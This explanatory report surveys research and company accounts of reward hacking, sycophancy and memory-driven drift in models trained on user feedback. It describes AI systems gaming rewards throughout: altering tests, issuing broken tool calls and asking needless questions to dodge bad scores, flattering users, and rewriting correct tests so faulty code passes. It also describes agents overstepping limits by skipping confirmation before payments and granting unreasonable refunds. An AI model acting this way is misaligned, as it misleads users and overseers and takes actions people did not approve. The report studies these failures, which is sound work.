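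In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave maliciously on unrelated questions. They used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code. They then asked the trained models 44 questions unrelated to that training, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Models rewarded for wrong answers often gave malicious or unethical replies, especially if they had not had safety training first.

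The researchers found a possible reason when they compared the internal activity of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, before and after similar training on wrong answers. The training had strengthened a pattern of activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". When they strengthened that pattern in the original model, it began to misbehave, and when they weakened it in the trained models, misbehaviour declined. Training on one fault seems to have made the model act more like a kind of character who has other faults too.

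Ordinary reward hacking had milder effects. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained on programming tasks. One copy had a lax grader that failed to detect when the model altered the tests that checked its code, and by the end of training this copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy had a strict grader and stayed honest. Neither gave a malicious answer to any of the 44 questions. But the cheating copy was more dishonest in other ways. It was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

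*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, says recent evidence suggests reward hacking is "highly generalizable", but that conclusion is too strong to apply to user ratings. Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded wrong answers or left a cheat unpunished, whereas users mostly reward good answers and sometimes approve bad ones by mistake. In a closer comparison, the team trained GPT-4o on errors people had made naturally, including poor solutions to maths problems. As long as the model remained coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. On this evidence, a chatbot that learns to flatter its users is more likely to become dishonest in related situations than to turn against people in general.

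### What simulated users can and cannot show

The main advantage of these experiments over observational studies is that researchers can identify causes by changing one factor at a time. Zhang and colleagues changed only the mix of users and saw endorsement change with it.

How often this happens in real products depends partly on how realistic the simulated users are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge two unrealistic assumptions in their simulations, that a booking tool fails every time and that harmful choices reliably turn out to be pleasant. Real ratings of Claude suggest that the second assumption matters, because approval was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values. The researchers reply that the problem would arise in a real product even if only a small minority of users resembled the simulated ones. Their 2% result supports this, provided the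 chatbot can recognise those users.

El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic about simulated people and cite work in which language models reproduced aspects of human thinking. *Moloch's Bargain*, their paper, reports misalignment in models that compete for audiences. Williams and colleagues also point to some evidence from real evaluators. In a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on people's judgements taught models to mislead those people about factual and programming questions. These evaluators were not casual users, but they could be fooled in a similar way.

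Simulated ratings were almost the only reward signal in the main experiments. Companies also use other signals in real training, and these may be enough to keep flattery rare. But companies have far more ratings and better training methods, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective. When they rewarded the chatbot for results up to ten messages ahead, which in theory encourages deeper manipulation, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

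Zhang and colleagues compared six released models that other teams had trained to be empathetic with the models they were built from. Five were more likely than their originals to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. One of them, Kardia-R1, endorsed these posters 64% of the time, compared with 30% for its original. The comparison is only a partial check because it cannot show that simulated users' approval caused the change. The empathetic models differed from their originals in training data and methods as well as in rewards.

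The models in these user-rating experiments were also small, with at most 27 billion weights, and much less capable than the leading chatbots of 2026. A more capable model might be better at recognising that its advice is harmful, but also at working out which users will reward it for giving such advice.

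## What happened when companies trained on live user feedback

Three companies have published accounts of training on reactions from real rather than simulated users. Meta ran a randomised test, Cursor described a system in daily use, and OpenAI explained a failure.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to react with a heart emoji. Han and colleagues considered several signals for training and chose hearts because their meaning is fairly clear, Meta collects enough of them, and people who give them tend to keep using the chatbot.

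Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, too few to score every reply in training, so the researchers built a reward model to predict hearts. They assembled one million examples from the chatbot's records, each containing a reply, the conversation before it and whether the user had given a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

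The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that had not about 85% of the time. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often replies received hearts in live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

But the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues tried to reduce its bias against justified refusals by filtering out the examples that caused it. The filter barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

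They then trained three versions of Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion weights. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made replies like it more likely. One reward model scored helpfulness as expert raters judged it, another scored safety, and the third predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed:

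| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart reactions come from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Per million prompts, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% interval for the increase is about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one enthusiastic user may give several hearts.

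The losses are harder to interpret. Helpfulness fell by about 16% in the aggressive version, but Han and colleagues point out that more training for hearts leaves less for everything else. The drop may therefore be partly due to less training in helpfulness, rather than to hearts rewarding unhelpful answers. Unsafe replies rose by a little over one percentage point in both heart-trained versions, so tripling the weight on hearts didn't make safety worse. The bias against refusals also had little apparent effect. The share of harmless requests that the chatbot wrongly refused fell from 14.9% to 13.8% in the moderate version, but was 14.6% in the aggressive one. The researchers trained only one version at each weight and give no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

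People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot then learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user had only just said hello, the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

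This is the best evidence from live use that users who do not coordinate can train a behaviour that hardly anyone wants. A user who put a heart on a goodbye probably meant that the conversation had been pleasant. Training on many users' hearts produced a chatbot that sometimes ended conversations at the very start. The three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, and goodbyes became more common each time that weight rose.

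A needless goodbye does little harm, and most of the other changes were in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its replies stayed about the same length. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may welcome warmth in these conversations, but bad advice there can also do damage. Han and colleagues did not report whether the warmer versions agreed more readily with users' mistaken beliefs.

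They preferred the moderate version, which they considered a good balance between hearts and helpfulness. For future training, they suggest rewarding a reply for its predicted hearts only if it also scores highly on helpfulness. Training would then reward a farewell when the user was leaving but not when the user had just arrived. They note that even with this rule, users would define the rewarded behaviour instead of researchers, as is usual, so the company would still have to study the trained model to find out what it had been rewarding.

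### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Meta collected reactions, trained on them and then tested the result. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run a much faster cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company used its customers' reactions to update Composer, its own coding model, as often as every five hours.

Each cycle begins with Cursor's software recording how programmers respond to the current version of the model. The company turns those responses into reward signals, using billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from real sessions, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through standard tests. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

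Cursor moves this quickly because feedback is most useful for training the version of the model that received it. Training today's model on reactions to last month's would make learning harder and be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, but users are harder to simulate than computers, and models sometimes detect the simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that a model may then use tricks that earn a higher reward in the simulation and behave differently with real users.

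Live training only supplements simulation. In simulation, a company can run the model on the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a customer's request normally yields one attempt, and a bad attempt wastes the customer's time. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people who find it useless will stop using it and give no feedback.

Most of the reward comes from implicit signals, such as whether programmers keep a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, live training of Composer 1.5 made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these gains are. Still, the results suggest that training on customers'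 reactions can improve a product in ways customers value.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained a broken tool call, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training made failed attempts less likely but didn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls could take up a growing share of the responses to hard tasks. This doesn't require intention, though Jackson and colleagues describe it as deliberate. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

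The second was to ask clarifying questions instead of editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit scores +1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question scores 0. If *q* is the probability that the programmer keeps the edit, then:

expected score of an edit = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

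An edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected score of −0.2, so asking a question scores better. This holds for every task where the chance of success is below half, however clear the programmer's instructions are. If a question instead scored −0.3, asking would be better only when the chance of success was below 35%.

Programmers want the model to ask a question when a request is ambiguous, but Cursor's reward did not discourage excessive questions. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. The company noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

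Both evasions are cases of negative reinforcement, because they became more common by avoiding low scores.

### Whether users expose the faults

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects or scores feedback. But they argue that live training also makes hacking harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Customers who are trying to get work done will object to a hack, which alerts the company to the problem.

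This has considerable merit in Cursor's case, because programmers can run the code and many have the skill to see what is wrong with it. Kongsilp advised trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and programming meets that condition better than most uses of AI. Cursor also gets the verdict quickly, usually within an hour of suggesting an edit.

But Cursor's own two examples only weakly support the argument. The company found that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company found the broken tool calls. Customers may well have complained about both problems, but the published account does not credit them with either discovery.

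The argument is also partly circular. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then a higher reward means a better model. That is correct, but reward hacking happens where the two differ. Users who dislike a behaviour can correct the model only if their dislike lowers the reward, and for a time neither broken tool calls nor needless questions lowered it.

How soon a flaw shows up matters most. If an edit crashes the program, the programmer will probably reject it within minutes. If it opens a security hole that nobody notices for 30 days, the programmer keeps it and the model gets a reward. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release 144 new versions in that time, each trained on feedback that counted such edits as successes. The company could reduce this problem by checking months later whether the code was still in use and whether it had caused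 any failures, but the results would come too late to guide updates made every five hours.

Some faults also please users. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot talked a customer out of a booking after the booking tool had failed. The customer might never learn of the failure and would then have no reason to complain, so live feedback would reward the deception.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That should discourage needless questions, since asking one doesn't complete the task. It would do less to discourage hidden defects, because a programmer who receives several hours' work at once has much more to check.

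### Cursor after its sale to SpaceX

Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models. According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept its agent harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work on code.

It is not publicly clear whether the five-hour cycle continued after these changes. In the Sequoia Capital interview, a few weeks after Composer 2 launched in March, Cassano confirmed that Cursor was updating its model every few hours from signs that users were "happy or sad". Later descriptions of the company's models cover other kinds of training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Composer 2.5 learned in a simulated version of the coding tool, with written feedback as well as rewards. In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok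 4.5* reported training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of programmers working with AI agents, but described reinforcement learning only in constructed environments. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours, again without mentioning live users.

This evidence does not show whether Cursor continued live training. The launch announcement does not mention it, but could easily have left it out because live training starts after a model is in service. Cursor did use customers' records, but a model can learn from a record of a coding session by predicting what comes next in the text, without any reward for pleasing the programmer.

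The company's terms still allow it to train on what many users do. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that if a user turns off Privacy Mode, the company may train its models on prompts, code and "editor actions". ConductAtlas, a site that keeps dated copies of companies' terms, recorded the same clause on 9 September 2026. The site's *Provision record* shows that the privacy policy dated 11 October rules out training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions unless the user has explicitly agreed or another exception applies. SpaceX could therefore continue the practice with the users who allow it, but the terms do not show that it does.

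If it does, its customers may be checking less of the work than they did in March. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes a rebuilt product that runs agents in parallel, and argues that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-assisted programming. Programmers who can't keep up with checking will report fewer faults, which weakens the argument that customers expose reward hacks.

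### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Programmers can at least test code. Many of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 asked it about matters that are much harder to check, such as personal decisions. That April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model and since retired, and withdrew it within days:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
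| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the effect |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account of the failure |

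OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model, as well as flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had not intended this, and it recognised that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health or encourage them to take risks.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a more detailed account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and bring in fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

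OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but each "may have played a part" once the company combined them. The company normally tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release.

Under the training formula, two changes can each pass a test that checks only whether training still reduces flattery, yet fail it when combined. In the invented case used earlier, flattery starts at 10% of answers, β is 0.02 and the net gap between the scores for flattery and candour is −0.05, so training reduces flattery to 0.9%. Suppose the developer considers two changes that each raise the gap by 0.0375. With either change alone, the gap is −0.0125 and training reduces flattery to 5.6%. With both, the gap is +0.025 and flattery rises to 28%.

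OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model's behaviour generally found no problem, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

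The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do better in a test based on those ratings. The testers were a more independent check, because OpenAI had asked them to judge the model against its written principles, and some of them did disagree with the test result.

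The company promised to change how it tests and releases models:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to staff who try out the model, and in some cases let volunteers test it before release.
- It would improve its standard tests and A/B tests.
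- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to revise its training methods and change how it collected and used feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on users' ratings.

Most of these measures address the failure directly. A test for sycophancy might have stopped the April update, and the new rule on blocking releases would have given the testers' unease more weight. The promise about long-term satisfaction is less clearly an improvement. It could help if people come to regret flattery, as many users of Claude seemed to regret actions that went against their own values. But Carroll and colleagues showed that a system rewarded over a longer period can also earn more reward by changing what people want. If months of praise make users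 fonder of praise, more flattery may also increase their long-term satisfaction.

### How the companies found the faults

The three companies learned of their problems in different ways and with different amounts of delay:

| | Meta | Cursor | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the reward | Chatbot users who chose a heart | Programmers, mainly through what they did with the code | ChatGPT users who rated answers |
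| What the model learned | To say goodbye too often | To issue broken tool calls and ask needless questions | To flatter and agree with users |
| How the company found out | Staff read replies and counted goodbyes | Staff monitored the editing rate, which revealed the questions | Staff reviewed early use and user feedback after release |
| How quickly | During the experiment | Not stated | About two days after full release |
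| Main evidence | Randomised live test | Company's account, with A/B tests of the benefits | Company's account of its own failure |

Meta's experiment provides the most convincing evidence about cause, because the researchers varied the weight on hearts and kept the rest of the training the same. Cursor's A/B tests measured the benefits of live training and did not test what caused the evasions. But the editing rate stabilised after the company changed its reward function, which is fair evidence that the old reward had caused the excess of questions. OpenAI's rollback removed the ratings signal, the memory changes and the fresher data all at once, so the return of more balanced answers cannot show which of them was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with and without the ratings, and it reported no such comparison.

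The cases also differ in how responsible the users were. ChatGPT's users apparently did like the agreeable answers, at least at first. Meta's users liked goodbyes in the right context, but the reward model failed to learn which context that was. No user rewarded Composer for a broken tool call. That fault arose because Cursor discarded the evidence of failure, and the same could have happened with paid raters or automatic tests. The comparison with fed animals therefore fits the ChatGPT case best, Meta's goodbyes fairly well and the broken tool calls hardly at all.

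All three companies saw unwanted behaviour despite good scores for user approval. The version of Meta's chatbot with the most needless goodbyes also earned the most hearts. Broken tool calls kept bad scores out of Composer's training, and ChatGPT's flattering update did well with its first users. Where the companies explain how they noticed a problem before release or during routine operation, they had checked something other than the reward, such as the replies themselves, the number of goodbyes or the share of responses that contained an edit. Such checks take little effort, but a company has to suspect a particular fault before it knows what to count.

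User feedback did help OpenAI discover its problem. It was among the signals the company reviewed in the two days after the release, which gives some support to Cursor's view that real users expose faults. But by then the update had reached everyone, and the same kind of feedback had helped persuade the company to release it. OpenAI also reacted quickly partly because the change was so obvious. A model that had become only slightly more agreeable might have stayed in service for months.

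We also know only about the cases that companies published. OpenAI had little choice about explaining a failure its users had already seen, but a company that finds a similar fault in private can correct it without telling anyone. These three accounts show that live feedback can train unwanted behaviour, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

### What another developer discloses

Under terms that took effect in March 2026, Cursor's competitor Zed stores a conversation from its code editor only if the user rates a reply. By rating a reply, the user agrees to let Zed store the conversation and use it to improve the product.

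This gives people more control than implicit feedback does. Programmers can use Zed without rating anything, whereas Cursor's customers have to accept or reject the assistant's work to use it at all, so they can withhold their reactions only by changing a privacy setting. The drawback for Zed is that it keeps only the conversations users chose to rate, and Morandi and Viswanathan found that averages from such a sample can be badly wrong. Without unrated conversations for comparison, Zed will find it harder to tell whether the rated replies were typical.

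## What assistant memory and continual learning add

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI changed their models by adjusting the weights, but assistant memory can change later answers while the weights stay fixed. A user's casual remark can therefore affect the next conversation without a training run or a review before release.

### How a remark becomes a lasting preference

Memory systems differ in detail, but most follow four steps:

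1. A language model reads a conversation and extracts short notes about the user, such as "is vegetarian".
2. The system stores the notes as text.
3. When the user starts a new conversation, the system retrieves some or all of the notes.
4. It inserts them into the prompt, ahead of the user's question.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer memory across conversations, and they usually seem to insert a fixed set of notes at the start of each one. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the resulting prompt as [M ∥ q], where M is the notes, q is the question and ∥ joins the two.

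Suppose Ana shows an assistant her plan for a café, gets an encouraging reply and writes, "Thank you, that's what I needed. My brother only ever finds problems." The system stores the note "Prefers encouragement about business ideas; dislikes criticism". Two months later she asks whether to borrow against her house to open a second café. She doesn't ask for encouragement this time, but the system adds the note to the prompt. The policy π(y | x) from the training formula hasn't changed, but x now includes the note. A model that would have flattered her 10% of the time without the note might now do so 40% of the time. Her thanks for a harmless reply has made flattery more likely on a decision that could lead her to lose her house.

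Memory can also change an assistant's answers without any reward, for instance when it stores a belief that a user mentioned in passing. Most experiments on memory test the effects of remembered beliefs, requests or past conversations, and few include anything like a thumbs-up.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at American colleges to use a GPT 4.1 Mini chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and measured two kinds of sycophancy, which they called agreement and perspective.

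To measure agreement, they rewrote ten Reddit posts about everyday conflicts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which is a set of notes a language model had extracted from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

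| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a profile, Gemini's rate would rise from 30% to roughly 75%. Llama's results are less reliable than the others because it answered some prompts with gibberish and the team had to drop 38% of the students' conversations for that model.

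Some of the increase did not depend on who the users were. When the researchers substituted unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A lot of text before the question therefore seems to make some models more agreeable. Length is unlikely to explain the effect of the profiles, because they condense the conversations. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than the information about the user.

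Perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on American political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer matched their views. Access to the conversations did not by itself change the ratings significantly. Answers moved towards a student's politics only when the model could infer them. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when it had inferred them very accurately than when it had inferred nothing. A model can become more agreeable in other ways without knowing much about the user.

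The results for GPT 5.1 and for Llama's profiles fit OpenAI's remark that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The other three models became considerably more agreeable with a profile, which suggests that such cases may not be rare. Still, Jain and colleagues could not test ChatGPT's own memory feature and built their profiles with a simpler method. The effect may also depend on what the user wants from the model. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate, and found that the effect of personalisation on the models' independence of judgement varied with their role.

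### What the notes leave out

Notes may do more harm than the conversation they come from because they leave out the other side of it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken belief. They then tested models on questions they had answered correctly without any context, and counted how often they switched to the wrong answer that the belief implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole conversation, but 18%, 34% and 41% of the time when it saw notes from the commercial memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0, respectively. On science and medicine, the rate stayed below 4% with either the conversation or the notes, so memory did far less damage where the model had firm knowledge.

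Mem0 draws its notes mainly from what the user says and tends to lose the assistant's corrections. Its rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (44%) or challenged it (42%), but fell to 7% when the user had conceded the point. Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and challenging the mistake reduced its rate from 25% to 16%.

Bensal and colleagues also varied the notes and the accompanying instructions separately, which helps answer the question the 38-user study left open. On moral questions, using notes instead of the full conversation multiplied the rate by about 1.55 on average, and using the memory system's instructions multiplied it by about 1.31. When the user had been right, Mem0's notes led the model to correct its answers to 87% of the moral questions it had first got wrong, so the notes seem to make a model follow the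 user whether the user is right or wrong.

Pulipaka and colleagues report a far higher failure rate. In their test of 18 models, the median model gave a sycophantic answer in 97% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, in 59%. The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic, so these figures don't estimate everyday use. They also tried inserting only notes that closely resembled the question. The strictest setting cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97% because the filter withheld nearly all the notes.

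### When agents write their own lessons

An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, may keep notes about its work as well as about the user. If it records what earned approval, one reward can be enough to change its behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers and kept its past cases and their ratings in memory. Its behaviour on test requests was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single run with ten test requests at each check, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But memory gave the agent that rating directly, whereas pooled training would have mixed it with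 thousands of others.

Mistaken lessons can also persist and spread to other tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two personal-agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one case, a user insisted that nobody should ever discard belongings and described a keep-everything method. In a new conversation, the user didn't mention the method and asked for a decluttering guide for clients. The agent wrote a guide that instructed clients to catalogue every item.

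The follow-up answers relied on the user's claim in 68% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 36% where it had not. Saving may not explain the whole gap, because an agent that accepts a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. But the gap was still 28 points when comparing runs of the same task. When the follow-up moved to a different subject, the rates were 43% with the claim saved and 18% without. In 39% of all runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by stating an opinion as fact. Newer models did better overall. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 71% with GPT-5.5 to 15% with GPT-6 Sol. But even among the newest models, the failure rate was 41% when the claim was saved, compared with 17% when it was not.

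A lesson that is correct in one situation can cause harm when a model applies it in another. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for a simulated user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes and then, in a new session, received tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment. Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time without notes, but 66 to 81% of the time with them, depending on the kind of task.

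The most common fault in the notes was leaving out the circumstances in which the user had spoken. For example, "go ahead, no need to check with me", said during a clean-up, became "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. If an agent should check first in 20% of its later tasks, obeying such a note will make it go wrong in all of them. Better notes would only partly solve this, because models given the full original conversation instead of a note also skipped checks in 10 to 60% of cases.

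Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with praise and criticism: models with memory overdid the kindness or severity a user had asked for. After a user asked for kindness at a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. After a user complained that soft feedback let errors through, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%.

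In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They wrote the procedure in their notes and later used it to rewrite correct tests so that faulty code would pass. On a benchmark that can be passed only by cheating, these notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that models that cheated once at a word game almost always cheated again when memory carried over between games, although two of the five models never cheated.

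Agents that grade their own work add another source of error, because they may score a wrong answer as a success. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, analyse an agent that chooses past cases in proportion to exp(Q / T), where Q is the score it stored and T sets how strongly scores matter. Take an invented memory of 90 correct cases with a score of 1 and 10 wrong ones, with T at 0.5. If the wrong cases score 0, as they should, the agent picks one about 1.5% of the time:

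10 × exp(0) / [10 × exp(0) + 90 × exp(2)] ≈ 0.015

If the agent has mistakenly scored them 0.8, exp(0) becomes exp(1.6) and the share rises to 6.9%. The agent then imitates those errors more often and may store the results as new successes. Searching by similarity instead of by score would avoid this increase, but the agent may still trust high-scoring cases more.

Even so, flawed memory can be better than none. On a benchmark of database questions, Asadolahi and colleagues' agent got 52.4% right without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% when the inflated grades were corrected. Accurate feedback can help much more. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) told an agent only whether it had handled each simulated banking request correctly. With notes based on those verdicts, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without memory. Unlike users' ratings,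 the verdicts were always correct. All three researchers work for The Memory Company and were testing its system.

### Changing the weights for fewer people, or more often

Developers could instead store such lessons in the weights, either by training a separate version for each user or organisation or by continuously updating one shared model. Both approaches would make faults harder to catch.

Time is one reason. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000. A version that handles a million conversations will show it about 1,000 times. A version that belongs to one person, or that the developer replaces after 100 conversations, has only a 9.5% chance of showing it even once:

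1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

Tablan and colleagues point out that each change to the weights requires new evaluation and safety checks. If a developer updated a separate model for each of 10,000 organisations every week, it would have 10,000 versions to test weekly. Testing the original model would not reveal what each version had since learned, and two users discussing a fault might be using different versions.

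The training data also changes with the model, because users react to what the altered model writes. Shao and colleagues saw a related drift in models trained on coding tasks that the models had generated themselves. Over 200 training steps, the models became steadily more willing to comply with harmful requests, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. No users took part, so this is evidence about repeated self-training, not about user approval. If each step is small, a developer who compares each version only with the previous one may not notice the total change.

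Some proposals would remove another opportunity for inspection. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) mentions methods that use no reward model and instead train a model on its own predictions made with hindsight. Meta could examine its reward model and find that it undervalued justified refusals. Without one, a developer would have to look for such a bias in the model's answers.

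Separate versions do at least confine the damage to one user or organisation. Frequent updates can also correct a fault quickly once somebody notices it.

### One household or a crowd

These routes are at different stages of use, and they resemble different ways of feeding animals:

| Route | Whose rewards count | Whose answers change | Stage | Nearest wildlife case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal memory | One user's | That user's | In use in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | One animal fed by one household |
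| Shared memory | Those of everyone in an organisation | Everyone's in the organisation | Systems exist; the experiment used simulated customers | Animals that share a neighbourhood's bins |
| Separate weights for each user | One user's | That user's | Research proposals | One animal fed by one household |
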